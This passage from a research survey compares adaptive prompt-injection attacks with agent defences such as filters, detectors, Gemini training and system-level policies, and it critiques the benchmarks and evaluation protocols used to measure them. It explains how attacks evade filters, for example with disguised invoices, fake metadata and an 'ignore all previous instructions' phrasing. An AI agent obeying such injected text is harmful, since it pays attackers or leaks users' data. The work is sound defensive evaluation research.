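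Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues obtained a similar result with white-box access in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They used 100 test cases from InjecAgent, an agent benchmark, to test eight defences on an agent running on Vicuna-7B and six of those defences on an agent running on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the fourteen combinations of defence and model.

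Plain injections succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. Most defences lowered these rates, in one case from 56% to 12%. But the adaptive attacks also added a string of optimised tokens to the injection, so comparing them with plain injections doesn't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of adapting to the defence.

For two defences, Zhan and colleagues separated these effects by also testing strings that they had optimised against an undefended agent.

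| Defence and agent | String optimised without the defence | String optimised against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

A perplexity filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that optimised strings look like gibberish. The filter caught 65% of ordinary GCG strings, but 1% when the researchers switched to a method that builds more readable strings. Paraphrasing rewrites the untrusted text, on the assumption that an optimised string won't survive the rewriting. The adaptive attack added a second string that made the paraphrasing model reproduce the first one.

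A fine-tuned detector failed in much the same way. It flagged 61% of plain injections, but only 1% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama when the attack was designed to fool both the agent and the detector.

A known weakness of the attacks was that they optimised only the agent's first tool call, while stealing data took two. The average success rate on Vicuna was 90% for attacks that needed one harmful action and 68% for data theft, so a better attack could probably have succeeded more often. The study was also limited to two small models and an attacker who knew everything about the system. The researchers tested each defence separately and did not measure its effect on ordinary tasks.

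### Google's tests of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable test that Google DeepMind ran on a commercial model. In the test scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise a calendar invitation written by an attacker. The attacker wants Gemini to copy the user's passport number from earlier in the conversation into a calendar event. The attacker doesn't know the number or the conversation, so one injection has to work across many conversations. The researchers scored each injection on 500 conversations that they had not used in the search for injections.

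Eight defences were tested on Gemini 2.0 Flash with three automated attacks: TAP and two others that used the model's output probabilities. The static test replayed injections found on the undefended model, while the adaptive test searched for injections with the defence running. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks.

| Defence | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
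| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning after the untrusted text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the untrusted text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without removing the vulnerability, as obfuscated gradients did for image classifiers. A real attacker could use either injection, so the higher of the two success rates is the tighter lower bound. For the classifier that receives the untrusted text, that bound is 68.2% rather than 14.8%.

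Two defences held up fairly well. One was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. The other was a classifier that judged whether the response made sense given the user's request alone, so the injection had no direct way to influence it. Shi and colleagues caution that both probably fit this simple scenario too closely, in which the attacker needed only one extra tool call. The warning could also stop users from sharing private information when they wanted to.

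Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. The researchers generated thousands of injections with their automated attacks. To get the safe responses, they ran the model with the warning in place and kept the responses that ignored the injection. They noticed no loss of general ability.

The training lowered the average success rate of adaptive attacks from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5, across three attacks and two scenarios. (The paper calls this a reduction of about 47%, which matches the drop in percentage points.) The gains were uneven. In the calendar scenario, the success rate of an attack that adds random-looking tokens fell from 98.6% to zero, but that of TAP, which writes ordinary prose, fell only from 100% to 94.6%. TAP's success rate fell further, from 99.8% to 53.6%, when the attacker used email tools. The training data had included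 the email tools but not the calendar tools.

Before running the adaptive attacks, Shi and colleagues replayed a large set of injections that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0, but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The set covered different tools, so the 18% isn't directly comparable with TAP's 94.6%. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at this static test.

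Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. TAP's rate was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0, which had the same warning but not the training. Most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning, and the training added a little.

### The dispute over unrealistic attackers

One objection to these studies is that real attackers have less access and less computing power. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant can't see its reasoning or a filter's confidence score, and usually can't try 800 versions of an attack. Zhan and colleagues list among their study's limitations that their attacker has the weights of both the agent and the detector.

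Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the defence and not the attacker's limitations. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems are secure because breaking them would take an impossible amount of computation. But a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs doesn't offer that kind of security. This reply justifies using their threat model to judge a defence, but not to forecast real attacks.

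The attacks also took fewer resources than the objection suggests. In the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at less than $10. The reinforcement learning attacks needed far more computation, so the objection is stronger for StruQ and Data Sentinel.

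White-box access doesn't explain the results either. The search succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON without any information about the defence, and TAP reached 94.6% on Gemini 2.5 without access to the model's weights or output probabilities. The use of the filters' confidence scores is a more serious concern, but an attacker could get these scores for Protect AI's detector by downloading it and running a private copy.

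Later researchers have built attackers that need less access. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing defences, includes an attacker that rewrites its injection depending on whether the defence blocked it or the agent ignored it. When it is unclear which happened, the attacker uses only the response. Ma and colleagues consider their black-box attacker realistic because it needs only somewhere to post text and enough money to rent a frontier model.

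*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that attacks are stronger when the attacker can see the target's reasoning, as participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition could. With the reasoning hidden, the success rate against Gemini 4 Argon was 34%. That is serious but well below the rates above 90% on 2025 models, so the older figures shouldn't be applied to current models without new tests.

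Another objection is that nobody can repeat a test that depends on people. Nasr and colleagues still recommend human testing because people found attacks that the search missed. They suggest that academics spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand and release code that makes it easy for others to do the same.

This objection applies mainly to success rates, which depend on who took part in the competition. One verified injection is enough to show that a defence can fail, and others can check it without repeating the search that found it. The main results also don't rely on the competition, because automated attacks got past all twelve defences. But people still chose the attack method for each defence and designed the scores, so another team might get different rates.

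Some developers now run repeatable adaptive tests on their own defences. *AttriGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that traces what caused each tool call, and tests it with an automated search for attacks that uses 200 evaluations per test case. The attacker receives a description of the defence and a summary of which tool calls it blocked. Other researchers can run the same procedure, but they would also repeat any weakness in its search.

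## When the benchmark, not the defence, sets the rate

A low attack success rate can have causes other than a good defence. The underlying model may already ignore the attack text, the defence may stop the agent from working, or the user tasks may give the attacker few opportunities. A benchmark can also inflate the rate by counting hijackings that no injection caused. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, helps separate the causes of a low rate because it tests the same agents with and without each defence, under both a static and an adaptive attack.

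### How AutoDojo searches for an injection

AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments, which together have 57 user tasks and 389 test cases. Ma and colleagues left out the workspace environment because agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of its cases, which would have wasted much of the search budget.

Each search covers one attacker task and the places where the attacker can write, such as a bill that the agent will read. It starts with a leaderboard of existing injections from AgentDojo's standard template and two earlier attacks, RL-Hammer and TopicAttack. (TopicAttack writes a fake conversation that drifts from the user's task to the attacker's.) In each round, a language model called the optimiser reads the five best entries and suggests why they worked or failed and what kind of defence may be running. It then writes one new injection,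 usually by changing a successful entry or combining two.

AutoDojo tries each new injection on every user task that reads the same document, and scores it by the number of those tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wants. After six rounds, the search returns the highest-scoring new injection. The optimiser, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the scores, the surrounding document and general descriptions of the main families of defence.

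The ten defences include several from earlier re-tests. Among the others, Reminder puts a warning before each tool output, and DataFilter is a language model fine-tuned to delete injected instructions. Progent and DRIFT use the user's request to decide which tool calls to allow. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument, such as a payee, came from untrusted content. Four of AutoDojo's six researchers also developed ROPE.

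The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, the model that was easiest to hijack. "Static" means AgentDojo's standard template.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack | Static attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
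| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

AutoDojo sometimes has a lower success rate than the static attack because Ma and colleagues don't let the search return one of its starting injections unchanged. They wanted to measure what new injections add. As in Google's tests of Gemini, the higher of the two rates is the better lower bound.

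### Robustness that comes from the model

The static attack hijacked an undefended agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in 1 of the 389 cases (0.3%). A static ASR near zero on this agent is therefore no evidence that a defence works, as with GPT-5 Mini in Nasr and colleagues' re-test.

| Model | No defence, static | No defence, AutoDojo | PIGuard, static | PIGuard, AutoDojo |
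|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4% | 34.7% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 22.6% | 16.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.9% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

PIGuard has a static ASR of zero on all five models. On GPT-4o-mini, it stopped 228 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On Haiku, it stopped one, and the agent completed 27 of 57 user tasks on clean data, down from 40.

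One filter, Protect AI's detector, had a higher static ASR on Haiku than no defence. The template succeeded in 11 cases with the detector and 1 without it, and 10 of the 11 were in Slack. Ma and colleagues set up the detector to delete the sentences it flagged, so it may have removed the most suspicious parts of the template and left a request that Haiku was more likely to follow.

A stronger attack helps test a defence only up to a point. AutoDojo hijacked the undefended Haiku agent in 7 cases, so even a perfect defence could prevent only 7 hijackings. Ma and colleagues ran each evaluation once and say they don't present small differences as findings. But they describe DRIFT's attack success rate as more than doubling on every model, and on Haiku it rose from one case to six.

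Newer models often resist old attack text because their developers have trained them on similar text. *AgentDyn* (2026), the other benchmark that AutoDojo builds on, acknowledges that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest frontier models. Its main purpose is to test whether defences leave an agent able to work.

General ability doesn't seem to explain much of the difference in attack success rates between models. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's rate in their public competition with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

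They also turned the competition's successful attacks into a benchmark, with at most nine for each pair of model and scenario. Most of the attacks came from attempts on the more vulnerable models, because participants had found few that worked on the robust ones. A robust model tested on this benchmark therefore mostly faces attacks that worked on other models, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect where the attacks came from.

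### Low rates from agents that no longer work

A filter that deletes content an agent needs brings the agent closer to reading nothing, and an agent that reads nothing can't be hijacked by injected text. With PIGuard, GPT-4o-mini's benign utility fell from 66.7% to 43.9%. DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a frontier model that Ma and colleagues tested separately, completed 89.5% of user tasks on clean data without PIGuard and 54.4% with it.

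On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard did best where it interfered most with the agent's work. In travel, the filter cut AutoDojo's success rate from 35.0% to 8.6%, but benign utility fell from 65% to 25%. In banking, it left benign utility at 56.3%, but AutoDojo still succeeded in 56.3% of cases, compared with 67.4% without a defence. Interference can't be the whole explanation, however, because on Gemini 2.5 Flash PIGuard lowered AutoDojo's success rate in banking from 23.6% to 1.4% with no loss of utility.

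Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a more extreme case when they added data-stealing attacks to τ-bench, a benchmark of conversational tasks. With a prompt-injection detector running, the ASR on GPT-4o fell from 56.1% to zero, while benign utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. Their own filter, the Sanitizer, also brought the ASR to zero, but the agent completed 59.1% of tasks.

Ma and colleagues report that AgentDyn's developers measured an attack success rate of zero for CaMeL on every model, but also a benign utility of zero. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because it needs security policies written for each environment.

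An agent that fails at its job can still be unsafe. With Protect AI's detector, GPT-4o-mini completed only 1 of AgentDyn's 60 user tasks on clean data, yet AutoDojo hijacked the agent in 19.1% of cases.

### Four earlier attacks at equal budget

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with four earlier adaptive attacks: TopicAttack, RL-Hammer, PISmith and AgentVigil. Each of the four could run the target agent as many times as AutoDojo does in six rounds. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time and the best of the four 23.1%. The rates were 33.4% and 5.7% against DataFilter, 28.0% and 18.1% against PIGuard, and 7.7% and 5.1% against Progent. One of the earlier attacks beat AutoDojo against DRIFT, and PISmith tied with AutoDojo against ROPE.

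The 23.1% is a poor measure of how vulnerable the undefended agent was, because AgentDojo's old template succeeded 58.6% of the time, more than any of the five adaptive attacks. An evaluator who used only the best of the four earlier attacks would have called the test adaptive and reported a success rate less than half the template's.

The budgets were also equal only in the number of agent runs. AutoDojo uses a frontier model to write its injections and starts from text produced by two of its competitors. RL-Hammer and PISmith train much smaller attacker models, which normally takes many more runs than they had here. When Ma and colleagues gave RL-Hammer and PISmith their published training budgets, both improved against nearly every defence, PISmith by a lot, though AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defences. The comparison supports AutoDojo as a test that needs few agent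 runs, but it doesn't show that searching with a language model beats reinforcement learning in general.

AutoDojo's own rate also depends on its settings. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it reached 26.0% after two rounds and 30.8% after twelve. Most of the later gain came in the travel environment, so six rounds was too few there. The rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when the optimiser was told whether the filter had blocked an injection and how suspicious it was rated. The optimiser began to write text that passed the filter but was worse at steering the agent.

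### How much the user leaves to outside content

Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks by hand into three grades, according to how much each request leaves to be decided by content that an attacker might control.

A fully specified request names the action and all its details, as when the user asks the agent to change their address and gives the new one. A param-open request names the action but leaves some details to outside content, as in "Pay the bill in this file", where the amount and the payee are in the file. An action-open request leaves the action itself to outside content. For example, the user might ask the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

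The table gives success rates on GPT-4o-mini. The first column of rates is for the static attack without a defence, and the others are for AutoDojo against three filters.

| Request | Cases | No defence, static | PIGuard | Protect AI | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-open | 24 | 87.5% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Param-open | 238 | 63.9% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 38.2% |
| Fully specified | 127 | 43.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 20.5% |

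When the user's request is fully specified, an injection usually has to make the agent do something the user didn't mention, and the agent or a filter can notice the conflict. But if the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, an extra item is already part of the request. The attacker can write it as ordinary data, so a filter that looks for commands finds nothing. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks similarly tells the agent to read a landlord's notice and follow the instructions precisely.

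The attacker has a similar but smaller advantage when the user leaves only the details open. In one of AutoDojo's cases, the user asks GPT-4o-mini to pay a bill, with PIGuard as the filter. PIGuard deletes nearly all of the old template from the bill, and the attack fails. AutoDojo's version looks like an invoice with a new payee account and contains no sentence that reads as an order to the agent. PIGuard passes it unchanged, and the agent pays the attacker.

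So the mix of user tasks affects a defence's measured ASR. At the rates in the table, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard would be about 17% on a benchmark with only fully specified requests and 54% on one with only action-open requests. The overall figure of 28.0% reflects AgentDojo's mix, in which only 6% of cases are action-open, compared with 20% in AgentDyn. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that tasks in existing benchmarks rarely require the agent to adapt to what it reads, so a defence can lower the ASR with crude refusals and still be unable to handle harder tasks.

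The evidence for the ordering is uneven. AgentDojo's 24 action-open cases come from only four user tasks, and one of those asks the agent to read a web page, which others might classify differently. Travel has no action-open tasks but supplies 91 of the 127 fully specified cases, so some of the gap between grades may come from travel being harder to attack. In banking, the only environment with all three grades, AutoDojo's rates on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash were in the expected order, at 66.7%, 23.2% and 13.9%. But the first rate is 6 cases out of 9, all from the landlord's notice.

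AgentDyn supplies 114 more action-open cases. Its GitHub and shopping environments broadly follow the pattern, but its third environment, which covers everyday errands, does not. There, attacks on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded more than 66% of the time for every grade. Ma and colleagues suggest that the agent read similar material in that environment whatever the user asked. If so, the success rate depends on how much of the attacker's text the agent reads and acts on, which the wording of the user's request only roughly predicts.

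Three of the system-level defences, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, mostly avoided the problem. Attack success rates against them stayed at or below 11% for every grade in AgentDojo on the three models in the main comparison. But on DeepSeek-v4-Flash with Progent, AutoDojo hijacked 5 of the 24 action-open cases. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, which blocks the attacker's payment or message. The same restriction can stop the agent from carrying out a genuine to-do list, and DRIFT lowered GPT-4o-mini's benign utility by 18 points.

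The measured success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares ordinary fixed-target injections with ones that aim for a wrong or harmful result close to the user's own task. With three attempts per case on MetaSecAlign 70B, the fixed-target attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time, compared with 36.7% for attacks seeking an incorrect result and 18.4% for those seeking a harmful one. None of these attacks adapted to the model, so the increase came from changing the attacker's goal.

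### Hijackings that the benchmark caused

Benchmarks can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found this problem in Agent Security Bench (ASB), which has 400 test cases. An ASB agent splits each request into at least two steps and selects tools for each step. ASB counts an attack as a success if the agent calls one of the attacker's tools.

The software, however, added the attacker's tool to every step, whether or not the agent had selected it. In one example, an agent acting as a financial analyst chose a market-data tool for the first step and a portfolio tool for the second. ASB then inserted a tool for fraudulent loan applications into both steps. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page or document cannot do this.

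Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed the forced step and let the agent choose from a list that still included the attacker's tools. On GPT-4o, the ASR fell from about 70% to 9.25%. (They also give the starting rate as 73.58%, but in their detailed results that figure belongs to an agent with a delimiter defence. The undefended rate was 67.5%.)

The same correction made much less difference to other models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the ASR fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%, and on Qwen3-8B from 13.9% to 10.8%. Llama's remaining rate may not measure how often it follows injections either. Bhagwatkar and colleagues noticed that this model tended to call every available tool at every step, which earned it a perfect utility score because ASB checks only whether the agent called the expected tools. An agent that does this would sometimes call the attacker's tool even without an injection.

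Running a benchmark with no attack can detect this problem. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests injections in long inputs, includes this control and counts how often the model meets the attacker's goal anyway. For one small model summarising emails, the rate was 2%. A background rate of that size would hide any difference between defences with attack success rates of 1% or 2%.

Scoring can also make the ASR too low. *INFUSE* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each of its attacks succeeded. In a check of 219 cases against human judgements, the model missed some of the successful attacks.

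### Overwritten files and strict checks

AgentDojo's faults mainly affected utility. In some tasks, the placeholder for the injection was where the user's data should have been. For example, when the user asked the agent to pay the December bill, the injection replaced the items, the amount and the payee. An agent that ignored the injection had no bill to pay, so it failed the user's task.

Some of the checking programs were also too strict. In one Slack task, the agent had to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice. The program required Alice's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before. If the attacker's task also involved sending Alice a message, a hijacked agent that sent both would fail the check, even though Alice had received a correct summary.

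Bhagwatkar and colleagues restored the missing content and rewrote the checks to look for the right result. After these changes, undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2% with an AgentDojo template that names the tool the attacker wants called. The ASR hardly changed, going from 34.2% to 34.3%.

The correction changes how the Sanitizer compares with having no defence. In the original benchmark, GPT-4o's utility under attack was 7 points higher with the Sanitizer than without a defence, so the filter seemed to prevent attacks from disrupting some tasks. In the corrected version, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the Sanitizer was about 1 point worse than no defence in the original benchmark and 9 points worse in the corrected version.

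Missing content may also have raised AutoDojo's success rate in some cases, since AutoDojo uses AgentDojo's environments unchanged. In its bill example, the file contains only a heading and the attacker's invoice, so an agent trying to pay the bill has no other account to pay. If the genuine invoice had been there too, the agent might have paid that one or noticed the conflict. Restoring the genuine invoices didn't lower the ASR for the blunt template, but that template doesn't depend on the agent mistaking it for the user's bill.

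### One filter and three near-zero rates

The Sanitizer is a general-purpose language model with a short prompt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues did not train it to remove injections or adjust the prompt for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | ASR, GPT-4o with no defence | ASR with the Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| τ-bench with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% |
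| ASB, original version | 67.5% | 16.3% |

They describe this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which the ASB result contradicts. They attribute the remaining 16.3% to attacker tools that looked harmless. With the forced tools removed, the attack success rate against the Sanitizer on ASB was 2.6%.

Much of the evidence suggests that the Sanitizer's three near-zero rates reflect attacks that are easy to spot rather than a very good defence. The attacks in AgentDojo use special tags and address the AI model directly, so a capable model that has been told to look for injections finds almost all of them. In one run, the same AgentDojo template got past the Sanitizer when the researchers wrote it in an unusual character encoding, because the filter decoded the text and passed it on. Bhagwatkar and colleagues built a three-stage attack that adapts to the defence, and it hijacked the agent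 protected by the Sanitizer in 30% of Slack cases.

InjecAgent's attacks have aged differently. Its "enhanced" versions add an emphatic demand to ignore all previous instructions. This raised the undefended ASR on Llama 3.3 70B from 69.3% to 93.0% but lowered it on GPT-4o from 8.3% to 3.8%, probably because OpenAI had trained the model to resist such phrases. InjecAgent also supplies every tool result in advance and doesn't measure utility. A detector reduced the ASR of the enhanced attacks on GPT-4o to 0.0%, but the benchmark can't show whether the agent could still do its job.

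A benchmark can't rank defences that all reduce its ASR to zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that evaluators stop using figures from InjecAgent and ASB, and use the corrected version of AgentDojo. But the corrections address missing content and faulty checks and don't change the attack text. The Sanitizer's ASR on the corrected AgentDojo is still 0.01%.

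## Protocols for strengthening attacks before comparing defences

An evaluator who compares defences has to hold something about the attack constant. AgentSecBench gives every defence the same injection text. AutoDojo instead uses the same attacker with the same search budget, and lets it search for the text that works best against each defence. The two approaches can rank the same defences differently.

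### Equal text or equal effort

Let p(d, c, x) again be the chance that the agent carries out the attacker's task in case c when it reads x with defence d running. A comparison with equal text measures

the average over c of p(d, c, x_c),

where x_c is the same for every defence. A comparison with equal effort measures

the average over c of p(d, c, x_{c,d}),

where x_{c,d} is the text that a given attacker finds for case c when it searches against d within its budget. Both averages are lower bounds on the worst-case success rate, for an attacker who may choose a text for each case.

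Testing every defence with the same attack text shows what each does to a known input. The test takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it exactly. *AgentSecBench* makes it more informative by running a harmless control beside every attack and subtracting the control's rate. It also records whether the forbidden string still reaches the model. The model can't copy the string if a defence deletes it, but might if the defence only adds a warning. These checks cover only particular strings on two very small models, and a defence that stops one string may let through a paraphrase.

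Testing every defence with the same attack text favours the defences that text was not written against. Suppose an evaluator has 50 test cases and two attack texts, one that someone refined until it got past defence A and one refined against defence B.

| | Cases broken under A | Cases broken under B |
|---|---|---|
| Text written against A | 30 (60%) | 6 (12%) |
| Text written against B | 8 (16%) | 32 (64%) |

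B looks five times as secure as A when only the first text is used, but A looks four times as secure as B when only the second is used. When each defence faces the text written against it, the attack success rates are nearly the same, at 60% and 64%.

New defences often get this advantage unintentionally. Published attack texts were mostly written against undefended models or older defences, and nobody has yet tried to get past the new one. Its developers may also have used those texts while building it.

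Equal effort removes this bias, but the result still depends on how good the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* compares four Gemini models as attackers against the same targets, with 100 scenarios for each attacker-target pair and 150 queries per scenario. The targets are models rather than added defences, but the comparison problem is the same. The table gives attack success rates.

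| Target | 3.6 Flash attacking | 3.7 Flash attacking | 3.8 Flash attacking | 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

An evaluator with any of the three Flash attackers would have found no weakness in Gemini 4 Argon. A stronger attacker can also narrow or widen the gap between targets. The gap between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash shrinks from 62 points with the weakest attacker to 28 with the strongest, and to 5 when the strongest attacker can use its full budget of 320 queries. The gap between 3.8 Flash and 4 Argon grows from 24 points to 53. Comparing targets at a single attacker strength is therefore incomplete, even if every target faces the same attacker.

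Attack effort can be counted in queries, computing time or hours of human work, and attacks matched on one measure can differ on another. If a defence makes many extra model calls for each task, an attacker with limited computing time gets fewer attempts against it than against a simple filter. The evaluator has to choose the measure that limits the attacker in the threat model.

Each defence should face the same available effort, although an attacker can stop once it succeeds. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a language-model attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds, making over 20,000 attacks against nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. The exception was a filter, written in ordinary program code, that checked each response before the user saw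 it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. If those are among the 20,000, the filter faced most of the attacks, which makes its result more convincing. The result may not apply to agents with tools, because a program can look for a known secret more easily than it can judge whether a payment is legitimate.

### The protocol of Jia and colleagues

Jia and colleagues argue that evaluators should test every defence for both utility and effectiveness, on varied tasks. They use different measures for defences that prevent the model from following injections and for detectors that flag injections.

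| | Utility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Average score on ordinary tasks | Average score on the attacker's tasks (attack success value) |
| Detection | False positive rate: share of clean texts flagged | False negative rate: share of injected texts missed |

They object to two measures that developers often use instead. One is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge model prefers the defended model's answer to a reference model's. The developers of StruQ and SecAlign had compared the defended and undefended versions of their models with an old OpenAI model and found that both versions won about equally often. Jia and colleagues compared each defended model directly with the undefended Llama model it came from. StruQ won 21.6% of the time and SecAlign 36.4%, whereas an equally good model would win about half the time. Average scores on one set of ordinary language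 tasks also fell, from 0.65 without a defence to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign, so SecAlign did worse than StruQ on these tasks despite its higher win rate.

The other measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen injected text a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A detector in use also needs a score threshold for flagging texts, and AUC doesn't measure whether that threshold is a good one. PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the same language tasks but flagged 89% of clean texts. Attention Tracker, which looks for injections in a model's attention patterns, had an AUC of 1.00 on exam questions but missed 69% of injected texts.

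The protocol's main rule for attacks is that the attacker wins if at least one attack succeeds. The test therefore has to include hand-written attacks, optimised attacks, and a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to the defence. Jia and colleagues don't fully follow the rule, since they report a separate average for each attack. Readers can see the success rate of the best single attack, but under the rule, they would report the share of cases that at least one attack broke.

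Some defences failed before anyone adapted an attack to them. StruQ and SecAlign mostly tested one attacker task, making the model print a fixed phrase, and reported attack success scores of 0.04 and 0 for gradient search. When Jia and colleagues varied the attacker's tasks, the same kind of search scored 0.88 against StruQ and 0.72 against SecAlign on exam questions.

GPT-4o-mini also failed against an existing attack, although OpenAI had trained it to rank trusted instructions above untrusted ones. The hand-written attack scored 0.68 on the language tasks and 0.75 on the exam questions. When users gave the model such tasks directly, it scored 0.71 and 0.73, so it did the tasks about as well for the attacker as for the user.

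StruQ and SecAlign both use markers to separate instructions from data, and the adapted attacks imitated these markers. With gradient search, imitating them raised attack scores on exam questions to 1.00 against StruQ and 0.88 against SecAlign. Adapting the hand-written attack had mixed results, shown here for the language tasks.

| Model | Original hand-written attack | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
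| No defence | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The adapted version did worse than the original even against the undefended model, perhaps, as Jia and colleagues suggest, because it was about twice as long. It still did better than the original against StruQ, so it must have exploited something specific to that defence. The small drop in its success against SecAlign is poor evidence that SecAlign resists this kind of adaptation, because the attack also got worse with no defence.

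The detector Attention Tracker made no errors on the language tasks with the original attack. Jia and colleagues then ran a gradient search for text that would both evade the detector and make the model do the attacker's task. The detector missed 66% of these attacks when the search could change only the text before the attacker's instruction, and 96% when it could change the instruction too. Every attack that evaded the detector also hijacked the model, so these false negative rates count only successful attacks. Without that check, they could include harmless text that evaded the detector.

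The protocol has no fixed budget, so "best effort" depends on the evaluator. None of the tasks in these tests involved an agent using tools.

### The three-stage cascade

Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose strengthening tests with a three-stage attack that saves computation by running each later stage only on cases where all earlier stages have failed. Stage 1 uses an existing AgentDojo template. Stage 2 uses seven deceptive templates that present the attacker's request as routine metadata or a trusted note, and some include an obvious decoy for the filter to remove. In stage 3, a language model rewrites the injection over ten rounds, using examples of earlier successes and failures, the defence's feedback, and a description of the defence.

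They ran the cascade in AgentDojo's Slack environment against their own filter, the Sanitizer, and an earlier one called PromptArmor. Both use a language model to look for injections. PromptArmor finds suspicious passages and deletes the matching text, while the Sanitizer rewrites the whole tool output. PromptArmor's developers had reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo, and the Sanitizer's was zero.

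| After | PromptArmor: added | PromptArmor: total | Sanitizer: added | Sanitizer: total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 8.0 | 8.0% | 0.0 | 0.0% | 8.0 |
| Stage 2 | 64.0 | 72.0% | 12.5 | 12.5% | 59.5 |
| Stage 3 | 3.5 | 75.5% | 17.5 | 30.0% | 45.5 |

(The paper labels the stage figures both as rates and as numbers of successful attacks. If they are numbers out of the 105 Slack cases, the totals are about 72% and 29%, and the final gap is 43 points.)

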